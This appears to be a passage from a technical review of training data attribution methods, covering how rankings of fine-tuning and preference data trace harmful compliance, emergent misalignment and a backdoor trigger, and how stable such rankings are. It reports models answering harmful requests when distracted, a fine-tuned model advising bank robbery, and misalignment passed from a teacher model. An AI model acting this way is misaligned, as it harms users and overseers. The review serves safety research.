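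Their gradient baseline was a version of LESS that used the same 150 prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless response. A third ranking used a language model's judgment of how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The researchers then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped the accepted and rejected responses in them, and repeated the DPO training. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining.

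| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected using the direction, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%, and switching their labels reduced them by 78%. However, switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs gave a 35% reduction. Compared with the random baselines, removal reduced harmful responses by 57% and switching by 67%. Removing pairs didn't harm mathematics or instruction following, but switching 30,000 lowered mathematics accuracy by about four points, whichever ranking the researchers used.

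The gradient ranking was better when removing 3,000 pairs, and the two were nearly equal at 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients capture local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for less similar examples, while activations capture meaning and remain useful further down the ranking. That may be right, but the results for random removal also vary by about 1.5 points with no clear trend. The reported confidence intervals, mostly about half a point or less, account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for variation between training runs. The gradient method also used a small adapter trained on 5% of the data, so a more faithful calculation might have done better.

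Ranking all the pairs took 12 GPU-hours with the direction and 128 with gradients. These figures exclude the compute used to find the 150 prompts. The researchers generated 8,000 candidate prompts, sampled 100 responses to each from each of the two models with a distractor and 100 without, and scored all 3.2 million responses with a judge. That is more than four times as many responses as the toxicity judge processed to rank the whole dataset.

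### Finding behaviors by clustering

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for behaviors without choosing one in advance. For random prompts from real conversations, they computed the change in activations from the earlier model's response to the DPO model's response, and compared each change with a random sample of training pairs. They then clustered the rows and columns of the resulting table of cosines, which resembles an attribution matrix.

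One cluster showed that DPO had taught the model to put headings in bold, and another showed that it had taught the model to reply to greetings at greater length. A third contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, including some with distractors. These prompts had positive scores for training pairs in which the preferred response complies and negative scores for pairs in which it refuses, so the clustering also revealed the conflict in the data.

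The paper presents the distractor behavior as a discovery of this method. The web version, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, says instead that the researchers first noticed the behavior because many prompts in the conversation data had the same unusual format. It does not claim that clustering alone would have found it. Clustering did point to the broader problem of harmful compliance, but a person still had to read the examples and recognize the problem.

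Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since studied the preference data for the newer OLMo 3. According to Ai2 (2026), which develops the OLMo models, the researchers predicted changes in behavior before a full training run and traced an increase in compliance with harmful requests to individual preference pairs. They also found a change that developers would be unlikely to test for: training had made the model more willing to write stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

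### The direction still depends on a prompt set

Projection difference uses no test prompts when it scores a document, but the choice of prompts has only moved to an earlier stage. If $d_i$ is the difference in activations between two contrasting responses to prompt $i$, the direction is usually

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

This has the same form as the mean query gradient, and averaging has the same effect. The number of contrasts varies widely between methods. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one method that uses a single pair and another that averages over many. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) generated 2,400 responses expressing each trait and 2,400 suppressing it.

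Xiao and Aranguri also filtered their prompts heavily, keeping only 150 of 8,000 candidates. They kept a prompt only if the DPO model gave harmful responses to it with a distractor and none without one, so the direction describes that pattern, not harmful compliance in general.

The researchers also tested whether averaging helps. They scored each training pair by its highest cosine with any of the 150 separate differences, rather than using the mean direction. Removing 12,000 pairs with this ranking left a harmful rate of 5.86%, compared with 3.30% for the mean direction. Removing 30,000 left 4.52%, compared with 2.86%. But the highest cosine was better for identifying the language models that had written the problematic responses. Removing all data from the four models it flagged reduced the harmful rate to 1.17%, compared with 2.33% for the four flagged by the mean direction.

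Directions built from different prompts can differ. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In one model, directions from two question sets were closely aligned, while a third, taken from an earlier layer, was not aligned with them but still changed the model's behavior on one of the other sets. In another model, the cosines were between 0.30 and 0.64, but adding the directions to the activations did not change behavior. The angle between two directions therefore isn't enough alone to determine whether they measure the same disposition.

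### What a direction captures besides the trait

Anything that consistently differs between the two groups of responses becomes part of the direction. If the responses with the trait are longer or mostly use one answer format, the direction will include length or format, just as a mean query gradient does. *Genesis Steering* (2026) notes that contrastive directions can mix refusal with style and capabilities, and that recent work has found several refusal directions rather than one.

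In the OLMo 2 experiment, the harmful responses came from the DPO model and the harmless ones from its predecessor. DPO had also made the model more verbose and six times as likely to use bold type, so the direction may partly reflect these changes in style.

An uneven choice of prompts has a similar effect. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers directions built by contrasting a model's correct and incorrect judgments about whether one statement entails or contradicts another. If the errors fall mostly in one class, the direction mainly separates the two labels rather than good reasoning from bad. Likewise, if all the refusals come from dangerous prompts and all the compliant answers from harmless ones, a direction meant to detect refusal may mostly detect dangerous topics. Taking both kinds of response from the same prompt, or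 balancing the groups, reduces this problem.

A common check is to add the direction to a model's activations and see whether the behavior appears. When Xiao and Aranguri did this to the pre-DPO model, harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% on requests with distractors and barely changed on requests without them. They conclude that the direction is specific to the distractor behavior, but a general push toward compliance would produce the same pattern if distractors already bring the model closer to complying. Their five highest-ranked training pairs support this alternative explanation, since in each one the preferred response complies with a crude or insulting request and the rejected response refuses. The toxicity judge, which took no account of distractors, also did nearly as well as the direction in most of the removal tests.

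A direction that accurately separates the contrasting examples may still be a poor measure of the disposition in training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses directions for eight traits to compare two ways of training false facts into a model. The directions separated held-out examples of the traits perfectly. On the training texts, however, only the sycophancy direction gave a consistent difference across all seven facts, and the paper calls this the hardest of the signals to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

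Even when a direction is clean, removing the training data it identifies may have little effect on the behavior. Bold formatting stands out in Xiao and Aranguri's clusters, but *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that targeted filtering hardly affects it in another OLMo fine-tune.

*Knowingly Wrong* also points out that fixed directions cannot flag a problem nobody anticipated. Kowal and colleagues tried to get around this by looking for activation features that appeared only after fine-tuning, in a 33-million-parameter model with a hidden trigger. Influence scores for those features, computed without any information about the trigger, ranked the triggering examples with an average precision of about 0.95. However, half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a random ranking would have scored 0.5, and the share would be far smaller in a production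 dataset.

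## Retraining tests on narrow fine-tuning data

Retraining tests can check rankings from both gradients and behavior directions. Narrow fine-tuning sets suit these tests because they contain only a few thousand examples, which makes it practical to retrain a model many times.

### What a retraining test needs

Every retraining test needs a random-removal baseline, because shrinking a dataset can change behavior regardless of which documents are removed. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a full dataset raised a misalignment score by 0.13, while fine-tuning on a random half raised it by 0.21. If a filter removed half the data and the score then rose by 0.15, the filter would seem harmful compared with the full dataset but helpful compared with the random half.

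Training another model without the lowest-ranked documents tests the other end of the ranking. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes an experiment that removed the top and bottom 10% and, as controls, random examples and those with scores closest to zero. These controls can differ from the lowest-ranked documents, which would normally be expected to discourage the behavior. But if nearly every document promotes the behavior, the lowest-ranked ones just promote it least.

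Because the random seed also affects the result, each condition needs several runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the outcome of one run on a training subset $S$ as $F(S)+\varepsilon$, where $F(S)$ is the average over random seeds and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of $F$ across random subsets. With $R$ runs per subset, noise multiplies the correlation between a method's predictions and the measured outcomes by

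$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The median $\lambda$ was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model. At 3.43, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only 0.48 if each subset were trained on once, and 0.88 if each were trained on twelve times. These figures are for individual queries, so $\lambda$ may be quite different for a rate averaged over many prompts. Pairing the runs can also reduce noise. *LoRIF* used the same initialization and data order for the full-data and reduced-data models in each pair of its leave-one-out tests.

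Removing 20% of the data from a single pass also removes 20% of the training steps, which alone could weaken a behavior. Repeating some of the remaining documents restores the number of steps but gives those documents more weight. If every document in the set is bad, this repetition keeps the amount of bad material the same, and any change in the behavior's rate comes from which documents are used. If the set mixes good and bad documents, removal also changes their proportions.

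The test should also include a baseline that needs little compute and only reads the documents, such as a safety classifier. If its ranking works as well, computing gradients was unnecessary. Some of the evaluation prompts should be left out of the query. Otherwise, a ranking can succeed by finding documents that affect only the prompts used to build it.

### What different designs can show

Removing documents tests whether they are necessary for a behavior when all the others are present, while training only on the top-ranked documents tests whether they are sufficient for it. Suppose 1,000 documents all teach the same habit and any 300 of them are enough to produce it. Removing the top 200 would change nothing, but training on the top 300 alone would produce the habit.

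A small set of examples can have a large effect when a model is fine-tuned on it alone. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples. When the gradients of those examples aligned with harmful responses and pointed away from safe ones, attacks on the fine-tuned model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The experiment shows the effect of fine-tuning on those examples alone, but not how much removing them from a large dataset would improve the model.

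Training separately on each tenth of the ranked documents tests the ranking in the middle as well as at the ends. Removal tests alone can't distinguish a ranking that is accurate throughout from one that is accurate only at the ends.

Another test is to add the top-ranked documents to data that does not produce the behavior. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* did this for refusal, starting from a training set of coding problems. This is a good test of whether the documents are enough to produce the behavior when mixed with other data, provided that another model is trained with the same number of random documents added instead.

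The linear datamodeling score uses random subsets, so it tests typical groups of documents. It works poorly when removing random documents barely changes the behavior, because most of the measured variation is then noise. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) also criticizes the score for assuming that the effects of documents are additive, which they often are not.

The same problem affects removal tests. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the examples with the most individual influence need not form the best subset. Removing the top 20% therefore shows how well that ranking works, but removing a different 20% might have a larger effect.

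### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, such as health, careers and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers but not after training on the correct ones. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

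This is a convenient test case because researchers know which dataset caused the behavior and can produce it with a short training run. The evaluation questions also have little to do with cars or careers, so keyword matching is unlikely to find the responsible examples.

Wang and colleagues think the model learns characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. If this explanation is right, many bad examples may be largely interchangeable, because they all strengthen the same character.

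Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when only some of the data is bad. In sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. A dataset made up entirely of bad advice may therefore contain much more of it than is needed to produce the behavior.

### The bad-advice experiments

Paulo and colleagues used the datasets of bad car, career and educational advice. They took 5,900 examples from each for training and kept 100 to test whether the model had learned to give bad advice in that domain. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, which they fine-tuned for one pass with a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

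To measure misalignment, they sampled 10 responses to each of 44 questions and had another model, Qwen 3 32B, score each response from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). Responses that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. They also computed the score-weighted query gradient from the misaligned model's responses to the same questions, and ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and with gradient cosine similarity.

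They trained 12 models for each condition, combining four initializations with three data orders. Each model gave 440 responses, so each reported rate comes from 5,280 responses. Random variation in the responses adds a standard error of at most about one percentage point to the difference between two conditions, and variation between training runs adds more.

For comparison, they ranked the examples with *WildGuard* (2024), an open classifier trained to detect harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. WildGuard labeled every training example unsafe, so the researchers ranked them by the probability it gave that label. The table shows the results for career advice.

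| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The two ends of the influence ranking differ by nearly 15 points, compared with about two for WildGuard. Influence also gave the larger gap on the other two datasets, and EK-FAC was only slightly better than cosine similarity. Ranking by training loss or length predicted little or nothing, so the result does not seem to come from removing unusually long or surprising examples. Keeping the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

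The researchers evaluated on the same questions they used to build the query. Even when they built it from only 22 questions, they evaluated on all 44.

Training on one tenth of the data at a time produced much larger differences. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points below. The rate fell across the whole range, though not at every step, so the ranking contains information about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones. WildGuard's ranking showed a similar but mostly weaker trend.

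A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, matched the full dataset's misalignment rate. When the researchers selected the 5%, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they chose. One pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment, but it took only about four steps at their batch size of 16, and the learning rate takes ten steps to reach its maximum. When they repeated the examples to match the full number of steps, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it. The single-pass result therefore doesn't show that 59 examples are too few.

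### Why removal had a modest effect

A model trained without the most influential fifth of the data still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. This is less surprising given the results for separate tenths. If the rates for the tenths fell evenly from 20 points above the random baseline to 20 points below it, and a model trained on several tenths had their average rate, the top two tenths would average about 18 points above the baseline. Removing them would lower the average of the remaining data by only 4.4 points, which is close to the observed drop.

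The same calculation predicts a rise of 4.4 points after removing the bottom two tenths, but the observed rise was almost 10, so the effects don't simply average. Perhaps the weakest examples restrain the model more when it also trains on stronger ones, but such interactions can't be detected from an influence score for each example.

Removing bad examples at random does little to reduce misalignment, even when the dataset also contains harmless examples. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of harmless conversations. Deleting a random quarter of the bad advice changed the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 26.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and deleting half gave 26.3%. Each figure is the average of three paired runs. All runs had the same number of steps, so the remaining examples appeared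 more often, and deleting half of the bad advice reduced the model's exposure to it by only a third.

Replacing the same examples with corrected answers worked much better. The rate fell to 19.5% when Epifano corrected a quarter of them and to 14.1% when he corrected half. This may be because, to first order, replacing document $z$ with $z'$ changes the measurement by $\big(\mathcal I_{\bar f}(z')-\mathcal I_{\bar f}(z)\big)/N$, so a corrected answer with a negative influence score adds to the effect of removing the bad one. Even if removal has little effect, then, an influence ranking could still help decide which examples to correct. Correcting the quarter that a language model judged most harmful lowered the rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter, but Epifano did not test an influence ranking this way.

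The influence ranking also partly reflects how strongly each example teaches the narrow task. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential 20%, the rate of bad answers within the training domain fell from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of these examples may cause less general misalignment only because the model learns less from them. A stricter test would be to train a model on each part of the ranking until all the models gave bad advice in the domain equally often, which equal training steps don't guarantee, and then compare how they answer unrelated questions.

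### A more accurate classifier that filters no better

Paulo and colleagues measured how well each method separated good from bad advice in their equal mixture of the two. They used the AUC, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171. The 20% of examples that WildGuard ranked highest were all bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's top 20%. Yet removing EK-FAC's top 20% left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's.

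Both results can hold because the AUC weights all bad examples equally. For example, a dataset might have five bad examples that contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units to misalignment, and five good ones that contribute nothing. A classifier could rank every bad example above every good one, but order the bad ones from weakest to strongest. Its AUC would be 1, but removing its top two examples would eliminate only 3 units. An influence ranking might start with the two strongest bad examples, followed by two good ones, the other three bad ones and the last three good ones. Its AUC would be only 0.76, but removing its top two would eliminate 9 units.

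The classifier has the advantage instead if one removes half of the data. Its top five examples account for all 15 units, whereas the influence ranking's top five include two good examples and account for only 12. The order of the bad examples matters when there are more of them than one plans to remove, but separating good from bad matters most when one removes as many examples as there are bad ones.

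This may partly explain why J Rosser and Dohun Lee got such different results in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. To check their methods, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed half of the mixture according to each ranking and trained again.

| Ranking | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misalignment rate |
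|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge removed nearly all the bad advice, and the misalignment disappeared. EK-FAC's advantage over random removal was only 1.8 points. With 800 responses per condition, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 1.7 points, even without counting variation between training runs. Random removal left the proportion of bad advice nearly unchanged but still lowered the misalignment rate by almost five points, perhaps because the model trained on less data.

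The size of the removal can't fully explain the results, however. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. In this experiment, it seems to have missed the bad examples that contributed most to misalignment, which is the opposite of what Paulo and colleagues found. The two projects used different advice, evaluation questions and harmless data, so it's hard to know which difference led to the conflicting results.

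These experiments also suggest caution in judging an attribution method by separation alone. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful responses from models already fine-tuned on insecure code. This comparison separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. Gradients therefore contain some information about which code is insecure, even though the harmful responses were unrelated to programming. But a high AUC does not show which insecure examples contribute most to misalignment.

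### Using another model's ranking

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Every model became misaligned after training on bad advice, and removing the most influential 20% of the training data always left less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. For most models, this gap was larger than with WildGuard's ranking.

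The models agreed only partly on which examples were influential. For car advice, most rank correlations between models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, but some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from different training seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between training runs accounts for only part of the disagreement.

Retraining gave similar results. When the researchers filtered training data for OLMo, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B using another model's scores, the gap between removing the top-scored and bottom-scored data was usually smaller than with the retrained model's own scores. Models from the same family didn't consistently give better rankings for each other. In the Qwen 2.5 family, for example, the 14B model's scores worked best on the 7B model, but the gap was only about half as large as with the 7B model's own scores.

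Someone with a large model could therefore compute a ranking on a smaller one and expect some benefit, but probably not the full effect. The disagreement also suggests that an example's influence depends on the model as well as the text. An example that changes one model's behavior a lot may teach another model little that is new.

### What makes an example influential?

The ten most influential pieces of career advice are mostly absurd. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random, and another tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist. The ten least influential are milder. One recommends a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, and another, fairly sensible piece advises a business analyst who wants to move into sales to practice pitches with friends. Removing mild examples like these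 makes the remaining advice worse on average, which may be why the misalignment rate rose.

Paulo and colleagues tested this idea by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and user vulnerability. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about what makes an example influential. *Concept Influence* also reports that examples within one category of bad data differ in how much they misalign a model.

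Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong answers than on obviously wrong ones, so obvious wrongness is not a sufficient explanation. However, models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical responses, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the responses were graded.

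Misalignment can also spread through data that contains no openly misaligned responses. In an experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model wrote responses and learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on them. Before each update, a judge removed incoherent or misaligned responses, which made up 15–20% of the total. The Llama student's final misalignment rate was 39.6% with this filter and 39.3% without it, and the rates for the Qwen and OLMo students also differed by less than one percentage point. The paper attributes the misalignment to a broad shift toward the teacher, not to a few bad responses, so a filter for harmful content alone would miss most of the cause.

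## How much the ranking depends on the choice of prompts

Paulo and colleagues ranked bad advice using 44 questions and ten responses to each. Someone who repeated their work with different questions would get a somewhat different ranking. The choice of questions is one of four things that can change the ranking. One can measure the effect of each by repeating that step alone and keeping the rest fixed.

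| Source of variation | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts are in the set | Draw new prompts from the same distribution | Trained model |
| How the prompts are worded | Reword each prompt without changing its meaning | Trained model, situations described |
| Which responses the model happened to give | Sample new responses | Trained model, prompts |
| Randomness in training | Train again with a new seed | Training data, prompts |

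### Measuring stability

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings as a whole. It is 1 if they put all documents in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated. But a retraining test usually removes only the top-ranked documents, so the share of documents that appear in both top-$k$ lists is often more relevant. Some papers report this overlap as a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared documents by the number that appear in either list. When Habibi and colleagues ranked 200 training pairs by their effect on refusal, the two rankings with a correlation of 0.86 had a Jaccard index of 0.67 for the top 50, which means that 40 of the 50 pairs were the same.

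With more documents, the top of the list can change far more than the correlation suggests. If two rankings of a million documents come from normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9, their top-100 lists will have only about 36 documents in common. The overlap is small because the scores of the documents ranked 100th and 200th differ by only about 0.18 standard deviations, while the difference between a document's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.45. Real influence scores have heavier tails, so a few documents may be far enough ahead to stay at the top whichever prompts are used.

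The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking would vary with a different set of prompts. It draws $n$ prompts at random from the existing $n$, allowing repeats, and ranks the documents again. Repeating this many times gives a range of ranks for each document and the share of resamples in which it reaches the top 100. This requires no new gradients if the attribution matrix is available. The three prompts in the first worked example give 27 equally likely resamples. Document C, with scores of 6, −6 and 0, ranks first without a tie in four of them and last without a tie in 16.

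Another measure is whether retraining gives similar results with both rankings. This most directly tests what a ranking is for, and it can show agreement even when the top-$k$ lists differ. If hundreds of documents contribute to the same behavior, removing one hundred of them may have the same effect as removing a different hundred.

For the same reason, scores for groups of documents can be more stable than scores for single documents. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models for tabular data that were trained on synthetic tasks from known generating mechanisms. When the researchers changed the seed or checkpoint, the stability of influence-function rankings was 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for mechanisms. For TracIn, stability was 0.80 for single tasks and 0.84 for mechanisms. The researchers also point out that two methods can each give reproducible rankings and still disagree,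 so stability doesn't show that a ranking is right.

### How many prompts a ranking needs

A document's mean score is an average over a sample of prompts, so its standard error is

$$\operatorname{SE}(\bar S_z)=\frac{s_z}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_z$ is the standard deviation of the document's scores across the $n$ prompts, calculated with $n-1$ in the denominator. For document C, $s_z$ is 6, so its mean is 0 ± 3.5. Document B, with scores of 3, 0 and 0, has a mean of 1 ± 1. Reducing C's standard error to 0.35 would take about 300 prompts. Document A scored 2 on all three prompts, so its estimated standard error is zero, but three prompts are too few to trust that estimate.

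Comparing two documents requires the standard error of the difference between their scores on the same prompts. For example, if one document scores 1, 5 and 9 on three prompts and another scores 0, 4 and 8, each mean has a standard error of 2.3. But the first document scores 1 higher on every prompt, so their order is much more certain than the separate standard errors suggest.

The spread across prompts includes noise from the sampled responses. As with the behavior rate, extra responses to new prompts reduce the standard error more than extra responses to existing prompts.

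The same reasoning applies to the mean query gradient. Scale each query gradient to length 1, and let $c$ be the average cosine between two of them. Each gradient is then $\sqrt c\,s+\sqrt{1-c}\,e_i$, where $s$ is the shared direction and $e_i$ is a unit vector specific to the prompt. If the $e_i$ are at right angles to $s$ and to each other, the mean of $m$ gradients has squared length $c+(1-c)/m$, and its cosine with the shared direction is

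$$\cos(\bar q,s)=\sqrt{\frac{cm}{1+(m-1)c}}$$

This cosine is the square root of the share of squared length given earlier. Its square is also the expected agreement between the mean gradients of two separate sets of $m$ prompts. The table gives the cosine and its square for $c=0.05$.

| Prompts in each set | Cosine with the shared direction | Cosine between two separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
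| 20 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Suppose $c$ is the cosine after curvature correction and, as assumed earlier, the covariance of the document gradients roughly equals the curvature matrix. The last column then also approximates the correlation between the two rankings. In that case, a hundred prompts would be enough for a fairly stable ranking overall, but two separate sets of a hundred would share only about 24 of their top 100 documents out of a million.

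Nobody knows $c$ in advance, but one can estimate how stable a ranking is by randomly splitting the prompts into two halves and scoring the documents with each half. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of $r$, the formula predicts a correlation of $2r/(1+r)$ between scores from the full set and scores from another set of the same size. For example, a correlation of 0.6 between halves of 22 prompts each implies a correlation of 0.75 between two sets of 44.

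### Prompts from the same template

These formulas assume that the prompts are drawn independently, but paraphrases of one scenario are not independent. In the earlier case of ten paraphrases of each of ten scenarios, suppose that the cosine between gradients is 0.8 for paraphrases of the same scenario and 0.05 for prompts from different scenarios. The mean gradient's cosine with the shared direction is then 0.63, compared with 0.59 for ten independent prompts and 0.92 for a hundred.

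Standard errors become misleading too. If a document's scores on two paraphrases of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.8, the usual formula gives a standard error almost three times too small. A bootstrap that resamples single prompts has the same problem. It should instead resample whole scenarios, then prompts within them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses this kind of bootstrap for image classifiers, resampling model configurations, then training seeds within each configuration, then images within each run.

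Even a hand-written set can contain related prompts. Of Paulo and colleagues' 44 questions, two are about scuba diving without training, two come from someone who fears she is pregnant and whose boyfriend has left, and four are about a child who may have swallowed something dangerous. The set is therefore probably equivalent to somewhat fewer than 44 independent questions.

### Checks with fewer questions and different topics

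Paulo and colleagues got similar results with 22, 36 and 44 questions on all three bad-advice datasets, which is reassuring. But the smaller sets were subsets of the full one, which guarantees some agreement. Even if the gradients of different questions were orthogonal ($c=0$), the mean of 22 unit gradients would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the mean of all 44, because half of the gradients are the same. With 36 questions, the cosine would be 0.90. Comparing rankings from two separate halves of the questions would be a stricter test.

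In their other check, they divided the questions into three groups, covering persona and worldview (such as which historical figures to invite to dinner), everyday interpersonal advice (such as how to make a quick buck), and safety and harm (such as how to put out a pan of burning oil). A ranking from any one group also predicted misalignment on the other two, and rankings from the matching group did only slightly better. Since these rankings had no questions in common, this is better evidence that the query gradients share a component related to misalignment. The questions about persona and worldview are also the least like the training data, so a shared topic is unlikely to explain the transfer.

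Habibi and colleagues' results for refusal were less stable, even with far more prompts. They drew three sets of 2,000 harmful prompts and scored the same 200 training pairs with each. Half of the pairs were refusals of harmful requests, and half were helpful answers to harmless ones. The standardized difference between the two groups' average scores ranged from −1.04 to 0.20, so which group had the higher average depended on the prompts drawn.

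The instability probably comes in part from how their score is defined. It is the dot product between the weights of a simple refusal predictor and the change in those weights after one training step. The predictor is fitted separately to each set of prompts, so a different draw changes both vectors in the dot product. The cosine between the weights from different draws was only about 0.8. A mean query gradient doesn't involve fitting a predictor, so it may be more stable. Habibi and colleagues regard these three draws as only indicative and recommend larger evaluation sets.

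### Biases that resampling cannot reveal

The bootstrap, split halves and smaller subsets all use prompts from the same original set, so any bias shared by every prompt is also in every resample. Document E, the set of formal letters in the five-parameter example, scored 3 on every refusal prompt, so its standard error is zero and every bootstrap resample ranks it above document A. The same would happen if all the prompts shared an answer format.

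Suppose a document's score on prompt $i$ is $t_i+b$, where $t_i$ is the score without bias and $b$ is a bias that is the same for every prompt. Resampling the prompts estimates the variation in $t_i$, but the constant $b$ has no effect on the standard error.

All of Paulo and colleagues' questions are single messages in English, and none of their rankings came from long conversations or tasks in which the model uses tools. The same model judged all the responses used in the rankings. In partial checks of the judging, its scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from GPT-4.1-mini, and removing a sentence from its instructions that expressed worry about harmful responses barely changed the scores.

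Detecting a shared bias requires a second prompt set that differs in whatever might cause the bias. Ideally, different people would write the prompts, using other formats and situations, and a different judge would score the responses. If each set's ranking is stable under resampling but the two rankings differ, the cause is something other than chance. One of the sets may be biased, or the two may measure different dispositions.

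### Does rewording the prompts change the ranking?

How a prompt is written can greatly affect evaluation results. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B between prompt formats with the same meaning. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

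These tests had correct answers, but behavior can also depend on wording. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared four prompts in each of three settings. Many models' results varied significantly across prompts in debates and in conversations where the model should challenge an unethical question. But nearly all the models gave stable results when a question rested on a false assumption.

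Averaging over paraphrases estimates the typical result better than one wording does, but it can hide opposite effects. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), changing the grammatical voice of questions from a social-bias test lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. A benchmark's original wording can also be unrepresentative. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's davinci model scored on average 21 points higher with the original instructions than with paraphrases, and that the ranking of the models changed with the wording.

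The behavior rate can change without changing the ranking of training documents. Suppose a rewording raises the probability of refusal on one prompt from 0.5 to 0.95 but leaves the direction of the log-odds gradient unchanged. The prompt's weight in the gradient of the rate, $p(1-p)$, falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, about a fifth of its previous value. If the same happened to every prompt, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. If only some prompts changed, or the gradients also changed direction, the ranking could change.

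Yu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that format affects attribution. In their experiment with invented functions, they added one distractor to the training data for every document that stated a relevant fact. The distractors matched the format of the test questions but were about functions the questions didn't cover. With distractors, TRAK found almost none of the relevant documents, and EK-FAC found fewer than before. The questions did not change, but if documents rank higher because they match a question's format, rewording the question will probably change which documents rank highest.

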